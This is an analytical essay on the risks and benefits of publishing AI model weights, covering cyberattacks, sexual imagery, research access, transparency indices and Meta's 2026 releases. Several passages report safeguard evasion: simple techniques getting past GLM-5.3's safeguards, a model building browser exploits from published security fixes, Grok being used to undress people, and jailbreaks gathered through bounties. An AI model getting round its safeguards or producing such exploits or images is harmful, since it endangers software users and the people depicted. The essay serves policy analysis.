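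Anthropic tried to make use of the lag. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues say that it can also build complete attacks, and that in their simulations simple techniques usually got past its safeguards but failed against Claude.

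Because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, this finding is worth checking against Barry's estimate. Six to seven months before August is January or February, which would put GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right if the two models have the same kind of ability in different degrees. Either way, the head start was measured in months, and Z.ai's staged release could not preserve it once the weights were out.

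A lag of several months also overstates the time defenders have for any one flaw, because someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing. In such cases, attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw, so the time that matters is the delay before users receive the fix.

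The lag hardly matters for the familiar weaknesses the NCSC warned about, because older open models can already find them. The organisations concerned could have fixed most of these weaknesses before any of the models existed.

### The three assumptions in 2026

Kapoor and colleagues were right about access to the most capable models. Selected defenders got Mythos Preview months before attackers had anything similar. But the defenders had this advantage because the developer withheld the model from everyone else. The conclusion that open models add little risk therefore depended partly on the best models staying closed for a while, which is close to what Seger and colleagues asked for.

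Kapoor and colleagues expected AI to favour defenders because they can see more of what happens inside their own systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, sees a difficulty in using that advantage. An attacker's agent can detect whether an attack worked, and little is lost if it fails. A defender's agent often has no clear sign of success, and it acts on systems that people are using. If it blocks the wrong connection, it may shut down the business it is meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step. Chismon does not think automated defence is ready to be relied on.

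Investment has been uneven. Large software makers now use AI, and Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that some fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand in one month. The organisations that use the software have not kept up, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving them exposed. Johnson also mentions outages in the United States that seem to come partly from installing so many fixes.

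The last assumption, a stable balance between attack and defence, is the hardest to judge. Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites early polling in which experts tended to agree. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) because, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. Kimi K3.1 Pro has not solved it. If open models' lag stays at four to seven months, one might do so between April and July 2027, though AISI has warned that past lags do not show whether open models will match the latest jumps.

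As of 3 November, officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is compatible with the NCSC's warning three weeks later. AI-assisted attacks can increase more than total attacks because some attackers are only changing their tools, and most of the new flaws may never be exploited. The balance seems to have moved towards attackers, but the damage done does not yet show a dramatic shift.

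### Sexual images since 2024

Kapoor and colleagues had stronger evidence for their conclusion about sexual images. They expected people to keep misusing image generators that were already public, however good the safeguards on later models became. They thought stopping the spread of these generators was generally not feasible, because the files were widely available and ran on ordinary devices. They considered it more practical to act against versions tailored to produce sexual images, and against the images themselves. The nonprofit Stop NCII, for example, already coordinated the removal of known images across platforms. Kapoor and colleagues were unsure how much new laws would achieve, since people can share images anonymously or through encrypted messages.

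In 2024 most of those laws were still proposals. The United States has since passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes publishing such images a crime, whether they are real or AI-generated, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act targets publication and hosting, where Kapoor and colleagues thought action could work. The limits they foresaw remain, because the removal rule depends on somebody finding and reporting the image, and it does not cover a generator on a private laptop. Victims can now get copies taken down faster, but that does not show that people make fewer of these images.

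Their comparison with closed models has held up less well, because it assumed that the developer of a closed generator would use its power to block these images. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to digitally undress women and children in photographs on a large scale. Grok's image generator was closed, but its developer, xAI, restricted the feature only after a public outcry. Until then, the closed model was as easy to misuse as an open one and much easier to find. Still, when xAI did act, it could restrict the feature for everyone at once.

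### A description of 2024 or a forecast?

Both verdicts describe early 2024 well. Kapoor and colleagues limited the cyber verdict to the risk "at present", so the attacks of 2026 do not prove them wrong. But their verdict of "low" would have misled a policymaker who used it as a guide to the next few years.

The verdict on images lasted better because the generators already in circulation are as easy to run as they were in 2024. The verdict on cyberattacks depended on defenders staying ahead of attackers. The places where defenders came under pressure matched the three assumptions fairly closely, which counts in the test's favour. Kapoor and colleagues did not set a threshold for changing the verdict, such as the minimum lag defenders need to prepare or a number of confirmed attacks.

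Seger and colleagues were right to warn about cyberattacks, though they offered less evidence than they should have. Criminals and states did start using capable open models once these existed. But Seger and colleagues were worried about attacks that disrupt a power grid, and most of the NCSC's cases are smaller break-ins that exploit weaknesses that should have been fixed years ago. However, the NCSC now expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

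The practical difficulty in applying the test today is that its results soon go out of date. Open models now take about four to seven months to match the cyber capabilities of closed ones, so an analyst who repeats the test once a year could miss an entire step in ability between assessments.

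## Research, scrutiny and innovation with and without open weights

A developer who withholds a model's weights makes it harder for outsiders to study the model, find its faults and build on it. How much society loses depends on how well other kinds of access would serve those people. In 2023, Seger and colleagues described several alternatives to open release that they thought could provide much of the benefit with less danger, and developers have since tried most of them.

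### What open weights let outsiders do

Kapoor and colleagues list eleven studies that relied on open models. One compared language models' representations of text with measurements of the human brain. Others developed watermarks for machine-written text, looked for ways to stop people extracting sensitive information, or trained models for medicine. The list also includes the 2023 study of character strings that broke the safeguards of closed models, which Seger and colleagues had counted as a harm.

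Scientists also need to be able to repeat each other's experiments. Closed developers regularly retire their models, and then nobody can check what earlier researchers found with them. Publishing a model's weights is dangerous because it can't be undone, but for the same reason researchers can keep using a downloaded model, unchanged, for as long as someone keeps the file.

A closed model can obstruct research even when researchers can buy access to it. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Eiras and colleagues add that companies often withhold the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, which limits how deeply outsiders can analyse its answers.

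A company that builds a product on a closed model depends on a supplier who may change or withdraw the model without warning. Eiras and colleagues argue that with an open model, the company can alter the model's behaviour, run it on customers' devices and decide when to update it. Banks and hospitals can also keep confidential records in-house when they adapt an open model.

Eiras and colleagues expect the largest gains for people whom commercial models serve poorly. Closed models often cost more and work less well in languages with little text online, and companies in poor countries may be unable to afford them. Programmers have used open models to build Latxa for Basque and LeoLM for German, and Kapoor and colleagues cite a similar model for Thai. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small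 model on the phone. Unlike an online service, the model works without a signal.

An open model is free to download, but the user has to pay for computing, staff and often extra security. Eiras and colleagues therefore think that whether it saves money depends on the organisation. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open developers usually don't see how people use their models, so they lack the feedback that closed developers learn from.

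### Integration, safety and capability progress

Seger and colleagues accept that openness speeds up AI development, but they distinguish three kinds of progress and expect openness to help some more than others.

Integration progress means finding new uses for a model and connecting it to other software. The paper argues that openness helps this kind of progress most, because many more people can experiment with the model and test how it behaves inside a finished product. Its main example, however, is the language-learning app Duolingo, which used OpenAI's closed model, so integration does not always require access to the weights.

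Seger and colleagues also credit open-source programmers with recent breakthroughs in LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. But the technique they describe is a different one, training a small model on the answers of a stronger one. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The example still supports their judgement, because one of the studies Kapoor and colleagues list used open models to make LoRA more efficient.

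Academics who study why models misbehave and how to prevent it often can't get enough access to the best models, and open weights give them that access. But Seger and colleagues add that some safety research needs only an API, while other projects need the largest models and more computing power than a university has.

Seger and colleagues thought openness would help least with capability progress, the effort to build more powerful models. In 2023, the computing needed to train a new foundation model cost $10 million to $100 million, and they expected that to rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. Volunteers can contribute ideas and learn skills from open models, but they can't pay for such a training run. They also doubted that faster capability progress is always good, and would count it as a benefit only if it increased the good uses of AI more than the harmful ones.

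The ranking seems right for volunteers and universities. It fits less well now that companies such as Moonshot pay for very large training runs and publish the weights.

### The least access each kind of research needs

| Kind of research | Least access needed | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Testing outputs, such as measuring abilities or bias | Queries through an API, to a version that stays available | Nobody can repeat the test if the model changes |
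| Fine-tuning, as in much alignment research | An API that allows flexible fine-tuning, with details of the original model | Queries alone cannot show how further training changes the model |
| Study of internals | Full or nearly full access to the weights and to the model's internal activity while it runs | Researchers have to change internal parts and observe the effect |
| Training-data analysis | The training data, and often the model as well | The weights do not reveal which documents the developer used |

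Research on fine-tuning can depend on details of the original model. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who wanted to measure the effect of one type of fine-tuning but could not compare OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3, because they did not know whether both had started from the same model. OpenAI could have told them without publishing any weights.

Open weights are not enough for research that depends on training data. To find out whether a model amplifies a bias or merely repeats it, a researcher has to compare the bias in the model with the bias in its data. Test scores are also hard to interpret without the data, because a model may have seen the questions in training. Kapoor and colleagues say that open developers do not commonly release their training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the description of the training data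 that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Was interpretability held back by lack of access?

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Seger and colleagues accepted that this work needs nearly full access, but claimed that lack of access to large models was not holding it back in 2023. They said the methods were not yet practical on the largest models, so publishing those models would not help much.

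The claim was reasonable at the time. The 2022 interpretability study on Kapoor and colleagues' list explained how the smallest version of GPT-2 handles one grammatical task. Researchers had little immediate use for GPT-4 when it took that much effort to understand a small part of a small model.

This stopped being true in May 2024, eight months after the GovAI paper, when Anthropic published an interpretability study of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. OpenAI followed in June with a study of GPT-4. The studies explained only part of what happens inside the models, but they showed that the methods could work on models of that size. Each company studied its own closed model, and outsiders could not do the same work on either.

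Access to a model's internals also helps with practical safety tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) cite research in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* in which testers who could see a model's internal activity got more robust results than queries alone would give. Outsiders can now study strong open models instead of closed ones, but many academics can't afford the hardware for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so computing power is still as much of an obstacle as access.

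### Staged release, with GPT-2 as the example

Seger and colleagues describe a staged release in which the developer gives the public API access to a small version of a model and then to larger ones, studying the social effects and adding safeguards between stages. If the developer has to add many safeguards, this is a warning against publishing the weights, because users could then remove all the safeguards.

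OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the best-known early attempt to give researchers access to a model before releasing it in full. While the public had only the smaller versions, OpenAI gave research institutions access to study bias and ways to detect GPT-2's text. It released the largest version nine months after the first, which gave the institutions time to work on detection.

Unlike in the GovAI proposal, OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage, so it could not withdraw even the smallest version or see people's prompts. OpenAI's failure to find misuse in those months is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been with an API, where a developer can inspect the prompts.

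Staging releases by model size has another weakness. Seger and colleagues themselves note that large models can have abilities that smaller versions lacked, and that users sometimes discover abilities many months after release. Months of safe use of a small model may therefore be poor evidence that the next, larger one is safe. It makes more sense to widen access to the same model gradually, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

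Seger and colleagues identified delay as the main drawback of releasing a model in stages. Useful applications arrive later, and a developer that stages its releases can lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. For this reason, they thought regulation might have to require staged release across the industry.

### Outside audits and safety bounties

In discussing outside scrutiny, Seger and colleagues distinguish simple bugs from complex safety problems. The developer can usually fix a simple bug, such as a login fault or a leak of user data, once somebody reports it, though users of an open model can also fix it themselves. Complex problems include abilities that appear only after clever prompting or fine-tuning. Finding them takes many people with different ideas, some of whom need to retrain the model.

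An audit gives selected outsiders access to a model before its release. The auditors may come from a government department or a private organisation, and usually test the model with requests meant to provoke dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 in this way before OpenAI released it. Auditors who need to fine-tune a model can do so through a special API, or download the weights subject to conditions.

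This arrangement is weak because the developer can choose a friendly auditor, restrict what the auditor sees and ignore the findings. Auditing was also so new that outsiders could hardly judge which auditors were good. Seger and colleagues suggested that governments require audits of large and potentially dangerous models, and that auditors publish their reports or share them with a government overseer.

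Safety bounties pay any member of the public who uses a model through an API and reports a new jailbreak or unexpected ability. In an early trial with ChatGPT, OpenAI offered prizes totalling $20,000 in API credit and received more than 1,500 entries. The company said entrants found little its own testers had missed, though it learned which attacks were most common.

Such a small prize fund may be more a feature of the trial than of bounties in general, since some hunters of ordinary software bugs have earned over $1 million in total. A more basic limit is that bounty hunters see only the model's answers, and in 2023 nobody knew how many problems they would miss as a result. Seger and colleagues suggested giving the best hunters deeper access after vetting.

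### Research APIs, gated downloads and plugins

A research API would let trusted researchers do more than ordinary customers can, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Seger and colleagues took the idea from a study by their co-author Ben Bucknall and others. Researchers could fine-tune the model more freely, and a sufficiently comprehensive API might allow some study of the model's internals.

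If researchers had to apply to a developer for access to its model, the developer would influence what they study. Seger and colleagues warn of "independence by permissions", where academics do good, independent work but only on questions that their access allows. A developer with too many applicants may favour people it knows or those whose research helps its business. Researchers may also not know what to ask for, because only the developer knows what its system contains.

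Seger and colleagues proposed that a body representing several interests decide who gets access, and suggested the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate. The taskforce later became AISI, but the companies decide AISI's access, as they do for other outside testers.

With a gated download, vetted recipients get at least the weights and training code and run the model on their own hardware. They can fine-tune it and examine every internal part, so this is the closest alternative to an open release. Its failures are also worse than those of other forms of restricted access, because one recipient can leak the weights to everyone, as happened with LLaMA.

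Seger and colleagues would reduce this danger by limiting downloads to people whose work requires them, and by having developers check and record each recipient's plans, past activities and funding. A developer could also mark each copy with a unique fingerprint. This may deter recipients from leaking the weights and help identify anyone who does, but it cannot undo a leak.

Plugins connect a closed model to other services, such as a booking site. Anyone can propose one, and the model's developer or an outside auditor reviews it before publication. This allows considerable progress on integration without releasing any weights. But programmers still depend on a company that can reject their plugin or change the underlying model, which is the problem for the product developers Eiras and colleagues have in mind.

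### Researcher and auditor access in 2025 and 2026

Researchers' access has grown, but mostly through cheaper ordinary use. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten programmes open to academics in September 2026, six of them run by leading AI companies. Six of the ten gave credits, two gave seats (user accounts), one gave computing time and one offered a mixture. Anthropic had announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. Credits and seats help people who test outputs or use AI in their own field, but they do not by themselves give access to a model's internals.

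Nine of the ten programmes specified who could apply, but six did not say how long access lasts, and seven reported nothing about what recipients did with it. Lavinda also describes one award of 25 seats to a team at a US university whose rules required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after the request, the university had issued only an automatic ticket. Lavinda was the researcher who applied, and this single case can't show how common such delays are. It does point to a failure that Seger and colleagues had not listed, in which a university holds up access that the company has already granted.

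Outside evaluators now test many leading models before release. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators see all internal activity and fine-tune the model. Evaluators often get only black-box access, and they typically have days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

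Short, shallow tests can miss a dangerous ability. They can also exaggerate one, because the evaluators have no time to repeat a test that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability may justify white-box access.

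Companies have reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators deeper access to a model. An evaluator with the word probabilities can work out parts of the model's design, and one with a version that never refuses could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls, contracts and practices from other industries can probably contain these risks. Some of the technical tools are not ready for routine use. Secure enclaves, for example, let an outsider run tests without seeing the secret parts of a model, but require every party to be online at the same time.

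Trusted access has gone furthest in cybersecurity, where Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start through Claude Mythos Preview. That is a success for restricted sharing, but its purpose was to find flaws in other people's software. Studying how the model itself works requires a different kind of access.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure how much AI companies tell outsiders. Several people who wrote the Princeton-Stanford paper, including Kapoor and Bommasani, help run it. Each edition gives a company one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing the sources of its training data.

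| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Basis of the initial scores | Public information | Developers' own reports | Developers' reports for seven, public information for six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the rise in transparency scores in 2024 to its requirement that companies fill in a report. On average, companies disclosed something new on about 17 indicators.

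Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that transparency then got worse. The averages don't show this well, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and several of the others became stricter. The companies' behavior is better evidence. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent, and AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

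The 2025 edition added or revised indicators on several of the GovAI substitutes. They cover whether a company discloses how it grants credits to researchers, whether it provides specialised access, who tested the model before release, whether there is a public bounty, and what its policy is on legal action against researchers acting in good faith. OpenAI earned the point for a bounty and Anthropic did not. Most of these points reward disclosure, so a company can earn them by clearly describing a very small programme.

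The index also tests the claim that open weights bring transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's public summary, reports that the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones in every area. The published figures imply averages of about 50 and 35, but most of that gap comes from IBM's score of 95. Without IBM, the open average is about 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the most influential open developers in the index, averaged only 30. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' caution that published weights make some scrutiny possible but do not guarantee openness about data, labour or a model's effects.

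### Measured use of open models

Mozilla's 2026 report includes a survey of developers, carried out with the research firm SlashData, in which 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its survey also found that open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach a finished product or service.

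When asked what made open models difficult, 27 percent of the developers named the cost of computing or infrastructure, 23 percent named the complexity of running them, and only 17 percent said the models were not good enough. These answers support Eiras and colleagues' warning that a free download can be expensive to use. According to Mozilla's figures, the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on a general index, but the open model's price excludes the staff and equipment an organisation needs to run a model itself.

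Open models are also widely used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. Eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter's customers probably favor open models more than other users do, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models.

All of these figures measure use, not economic value. If open models disappeared, many of the same developers would pay for closed ones, and the loss would be the extra cost plus the value of whatever they could no longer build. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues' eleven studies show that researchers did valuable work with open models, but not how much of it they could have done through a good research API.

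## Whether open weights spread control over AI

The developer of a closed model sets its price, decides what it will refuse to do, and can change or withdraw it at any time. A handful of companies have this power over the most capable models. Supporters of open weights argue that publishing the weights reduces this power, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own terms. Even a good research API would not have this effect, because it would let scientists study the model but leave the company in control of it.

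### More decision-makers and more competitors

According to Kapoor and colleagues, publishing a model's weights can spread power by letting more people decide what the model is allowed to do and letting more companies compete.

The developer of a closed model decides which answers are acceptable for everyone who uses it. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the power of social media platforms, because people increasingly get information and communicate through AI models. If the weights are public, other developers can retrain the model and choose differently. In February 2025, for example, the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Few people have the skill and computing power to retrain a model, so most will accept the choices of the original developer or of whoever adapted the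 model for them.

Open weights could increase competition because a company that downloads a model can spend money on its product instead of on training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the whole Llama 2 series would cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. They also hope that open models will reduce "monoculture", where many products depend on the same model and fail in the same way. If companies customise their models, the models should have fewer failures in common. They compare monoculture to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a huge number of computers because so many used similar processors.

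### Four meanings of democratising AI

People often say that open weights democratise AI. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things this could mean, and think openness helps with some of them much more than others.

| What becomes more democratic | Meaning | What open weights add | What they leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | More people help to design and build AI | The most, since outside programmers can study and change the model | Few can afford to train a leading model themselves |
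| Use | More people can use AI and benefit from it | Programmers can adapt models to different needs | Most people still need a simple, finished product |
| Profits | The wealth from AI spreads more widely | Users pay the developer nothing, and its products face more rivals | Large companies can absorb outsiders' improvements |
| Governance | The public influences how companies build, share and use AI | The least, since influence passes mainly to other developers | Most people affected by AI still have no say |

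Even in AI development, the people who gain influence from open weights are not representative of the public. Seger and colleagues note that open-source programmers tend to be similar in income, culture, gender and location, although some groups, such as EleutherAI, have members on at least four continents.

People can also benefit from a model without access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a system that discovers drugs but could also discover poisons. A few authorised people could run it under controlled conditions, and everyone who needed the resulting medicines could have them. To spread profits, Seger and colleagues suggest taxes, payments to the people whose work went into the training data, and a "windfall clause", in which a developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits.

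They rank governance last partly because publishing a model affects many people, but the developer usually makes the decision alone. When Meta released Llama 2, it gave up control of the model, but the public had no part in that decision.

This ranking weakens the Princeton-Stanford argument less than it appears to, because deciding what a model may say is a form of governance, and open weights let more people decide it. Seger and colleagues accept that other developers gain influence this way, but they don't think that spreading power among many programmers and companies gives it to the public.

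### What stays closed

In August 2023, a month before the GovAI paper, three critics of the technology industry published a much more sceptical account, *Open (For Business)*. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) went through everything a company needs to build and run a large AI model, and found that the same companies still control most of it when the weights are public.

Computing power is the biggest obstacle. Most developers trained their models with CUDA, Nvidia software that works only with Nvidia's processors. Serving a model to the public can cost even more than training it. Widder and colleagues cite a rough estimate that ChatGPT used more computing power every week than GPT-4's entire training run. Stanford researchers built the chatbot Alpaca from a model small enough to run on a laptop, but took their public version offline because of its running costs and false answers.

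Data is easier to get, but it takes a lot of work to prepare. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages, but developers have to filter it and combine it with other sources. The BigScience project used 498 datasets for its open model BLOOM. Companies also pay people, often very little, to label data and rate a model's answers, and they publish hardly anything about this work.

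Even free development software can strengthen the company that provides it. Meta created PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building AI models. In 2023, three of PyTorch's four lead contributors worked for Meta, and the fourth had worked there before. That year, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that PyTorch's popularity made it easier for Meta to use outsiders' work in its products.

A start-up that fine-tunes an open model usually has to rent computers from a large company, and it inherits the choices the original developer made in training. Widder and colleagues call products built this way "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". They also doubt that open models prevent monoculture, because thousands of products built on a few popular open models would share those models' weaknesses.

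Both sides of the debate over release accept much of this. Seger and colleagues quote the paper on the resources that open models do not make accessible. Kapoor and colleagues cite it when they concede that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in chips and computing. Open Future, an organisation that promotes openness, agrees in *AI and the Commons* (2024) that openness alone is no "magic bullet". Widder and colleagues take no position on whether openness is good overall, but accept that some open models make reuse and outside scrutiny easier.

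The remaining disagreement is about how much opening one layer of the industry helps. A hospital that can choose among ten models is better off than one with a single supplier, even if all ten run on Nvidia's chips. But that choice does little for a company that wants the independence Widder and colleagues have in mind, which is the ability to train a rival model from scratch.

### Could the GovAI alternatives bind a company?

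Seger and colleagues propose giving the public direct influence over AI companies. A company or government could call a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot to resemble the wider population study a question and recommend an answer. Online platforms such as Pol.is can collect and summarise many more people's views at low cost. By 2023 Meta had held a near-global consultation of this kind, and OpenAI was funding experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI.

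Other proposals change how the company itself is governed. One is to make it a public benefit corporation, whose directors have clearer legal grounds to put public benefit ahead of shareholders' interests. Anthropic was one by 2023, but this status does not require a company to involve the public. A firmer arrangement is a golden share, which can outvote all other shares. A trust could hold this share on the public's behalf, and a committee elected by the people affected or chosen by lottery could run the trust.

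An oversight board could also have public members. Citizens chosen by lot might pick them from a list of nominees, and two or three members might have to follow a public poll or assembly when they vote. Finally, governments could regulate companies, for instance by requiring them to get permission before releasing a large model. Seger and colleagues want a broad range of groups to help write such rules so that the AI industry does not control its own regulator.

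They do not compare how firmly these measures would bind a company. The table below does so by inference from how each one works.

| Measure | What it can secure | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Permanent access to one model | Keep the next model closed |
| Citizens' assembly | A considered public view | Ignore the recommendation |
| Public benefit status | Legal room to put the public first | Define public benefit to suit itself |
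| Oversight board | Control of the decisions in its charter | Keep important decisions out of the charter |
| Golden share | A veto over decisions put to shareholders | Avoid putting a decision to a vote |
| Regulation | Duties covering present and future models | Lobby for weak rules or weak enforcement |

Publishing an existing model's weights is the firmest constraint on a company's control over it, because the company can no longer restrict the copies or charge for them. Promises built into a company's structure are easier to undo. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, but by March 2019 it had created a for-profit arm that could pay its first investors up to 100 times their money.

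Publishing weights, however, doesn't make a company release its next model or stop it from building one the public doesn't want. Regulation and a golden share can cover those decisions. They could also protect people who never use AI but might suffer from someone else's misuse of it, whereas publication gives those people no additional say. Regulation and a golden share are therefore more useful than open weights if the worry is what the company will do next, but all the alternatives are poor substitutes if the worry is that a supplier will exploit its customers.

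### Mozilla's statement and Meta's letter

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* made the public case for openness in October 2023. Its signatories accepted that people can misuse open models, but pointed out that people misuse closed technology too. They called it naive or even dangerous to believe that only tight private control could protect society, and warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They wanted to support independent research, help the public and regulators scrutinize AI, and make it easier for new companies to start.

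More than 1,800 people signed. The first 82 names include nine people who co-wrote the Princeton-Stanford paper, as well as staff from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face and an investor from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These companies had money at stake, but many other signatories did not, including the journalist Maria Ressa, a lawyer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, where West also works.

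The statement is weak evidence because it appeals to history without giving examples. Its signatories also openly disagreed about how developers should release models, so someone could sign it and still believe that a particular model was too dangerous to publish.

Meta made a more detailed case in July 2024, when it published Llama 3.1. In a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg predicted that open models would beat closed ones, as the open-source operating system Linux had beaten closed versions of Unix. He told developers that they could adapt Llama to their needs, keep their data private and avoid dependence on one supplier. He also said that the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, cost about half as much to run as closed models such as GPT-4o.

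Zuckerberg acknowledged that releasing Llama's weights would benefit Meta. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor for AI too. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. He also expected outside developers to improve Llama and the tools around it. He argued that society would benefit because openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and institutions with more computing power could use open models to defend against attackers with less.

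Customers can check the claims about cost, privacy and dependence on a supplier for themselves, whatever Meta's motives. Meta didn't make its money from selling models, so it could release them openly without losing sales, but that doesn't settle whether other companies should do the same. The argument about power is harder to separate from Meta's interest, because in 2024 Meta was trying to catch up with companies that sold closed models. Its commitment to that argument would be better tested once it had a model that it stood to gain from keeping closed.

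### Where Meta stands in 2026

Zuckerberg became more cautious within a year. In July 2025, he said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In April 2026, Meta announced Muse Spark, a model with private weights.

Meta returned to open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a personal computer. Zuckerberg published a new essay the same day. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he warned that everyone else would be worse off if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence. He also criticised other developers for building AI mainly for institutions rather than individuals.

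Meta promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 as well. By early September it had released the newer Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) ranks it above every earlier open-weight model from the United States.

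Meta kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that competitors keeping their most powerful models secret could be dangerous.

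In 2026, Meta releases the weights of good models but not those of its best one. This resembles what Seger and colleagues recommended for models that prove too risky, but a company that wanted customers to pay for its best product would do the same. Kitson adds that Meta has released no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders can hardly judge how much safety influenced the decision.

Zuckerberg has offered one new check on Meta's choices. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases meet them. The board resembles the oversight boards in the GovAI paper, except that the public doesn't choose any of its members. Zuckerberg also controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, which limits how far any board there can oppose him.

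### Who gained from open weights

Chinese companies have taken the lead in open models from Meta, which held it in 2023. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that before Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam came out in October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one. The two releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. A week later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the best closed models.

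Companies in more countries now make models close to the frontier, which is some evidence against the fear that a few American companies would control AI. But open weights may not have caused this change. Moonshot and its Chinese competitors paid for their own large training runs, so they are not the small firms that Kapoor and colleagues expected to benefit from free model downloads. They spread power mostly by giving customers another supplier.

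This appears to have affected prices. TechCentral.ie reported in August 2026 that cheaper open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had pushed American companies to lower their prices and build cheaper models themselves. The report is a journalist's account of the market rather than a measurement. Better chips and more efficient software also make AI cheaper, so nobody can tell from falling prices alone how much of the drop was due to open weights.

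The evidence on adoption is better. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, half of developers used both open and closed models. A customer who already uses both can move work from one to the other if a supplier raises its prices. But the survey did not cover how often people switch, and its respondents use AI far more than most people do.

Access to chips remains the weak point of the argument from competition. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers depend on hardware that a foreign government can withhold. Publishing Kimi's weights helps Moonshot reach users its own overloaded computers cannot serve, but the company still needs its own chips to train the next model.

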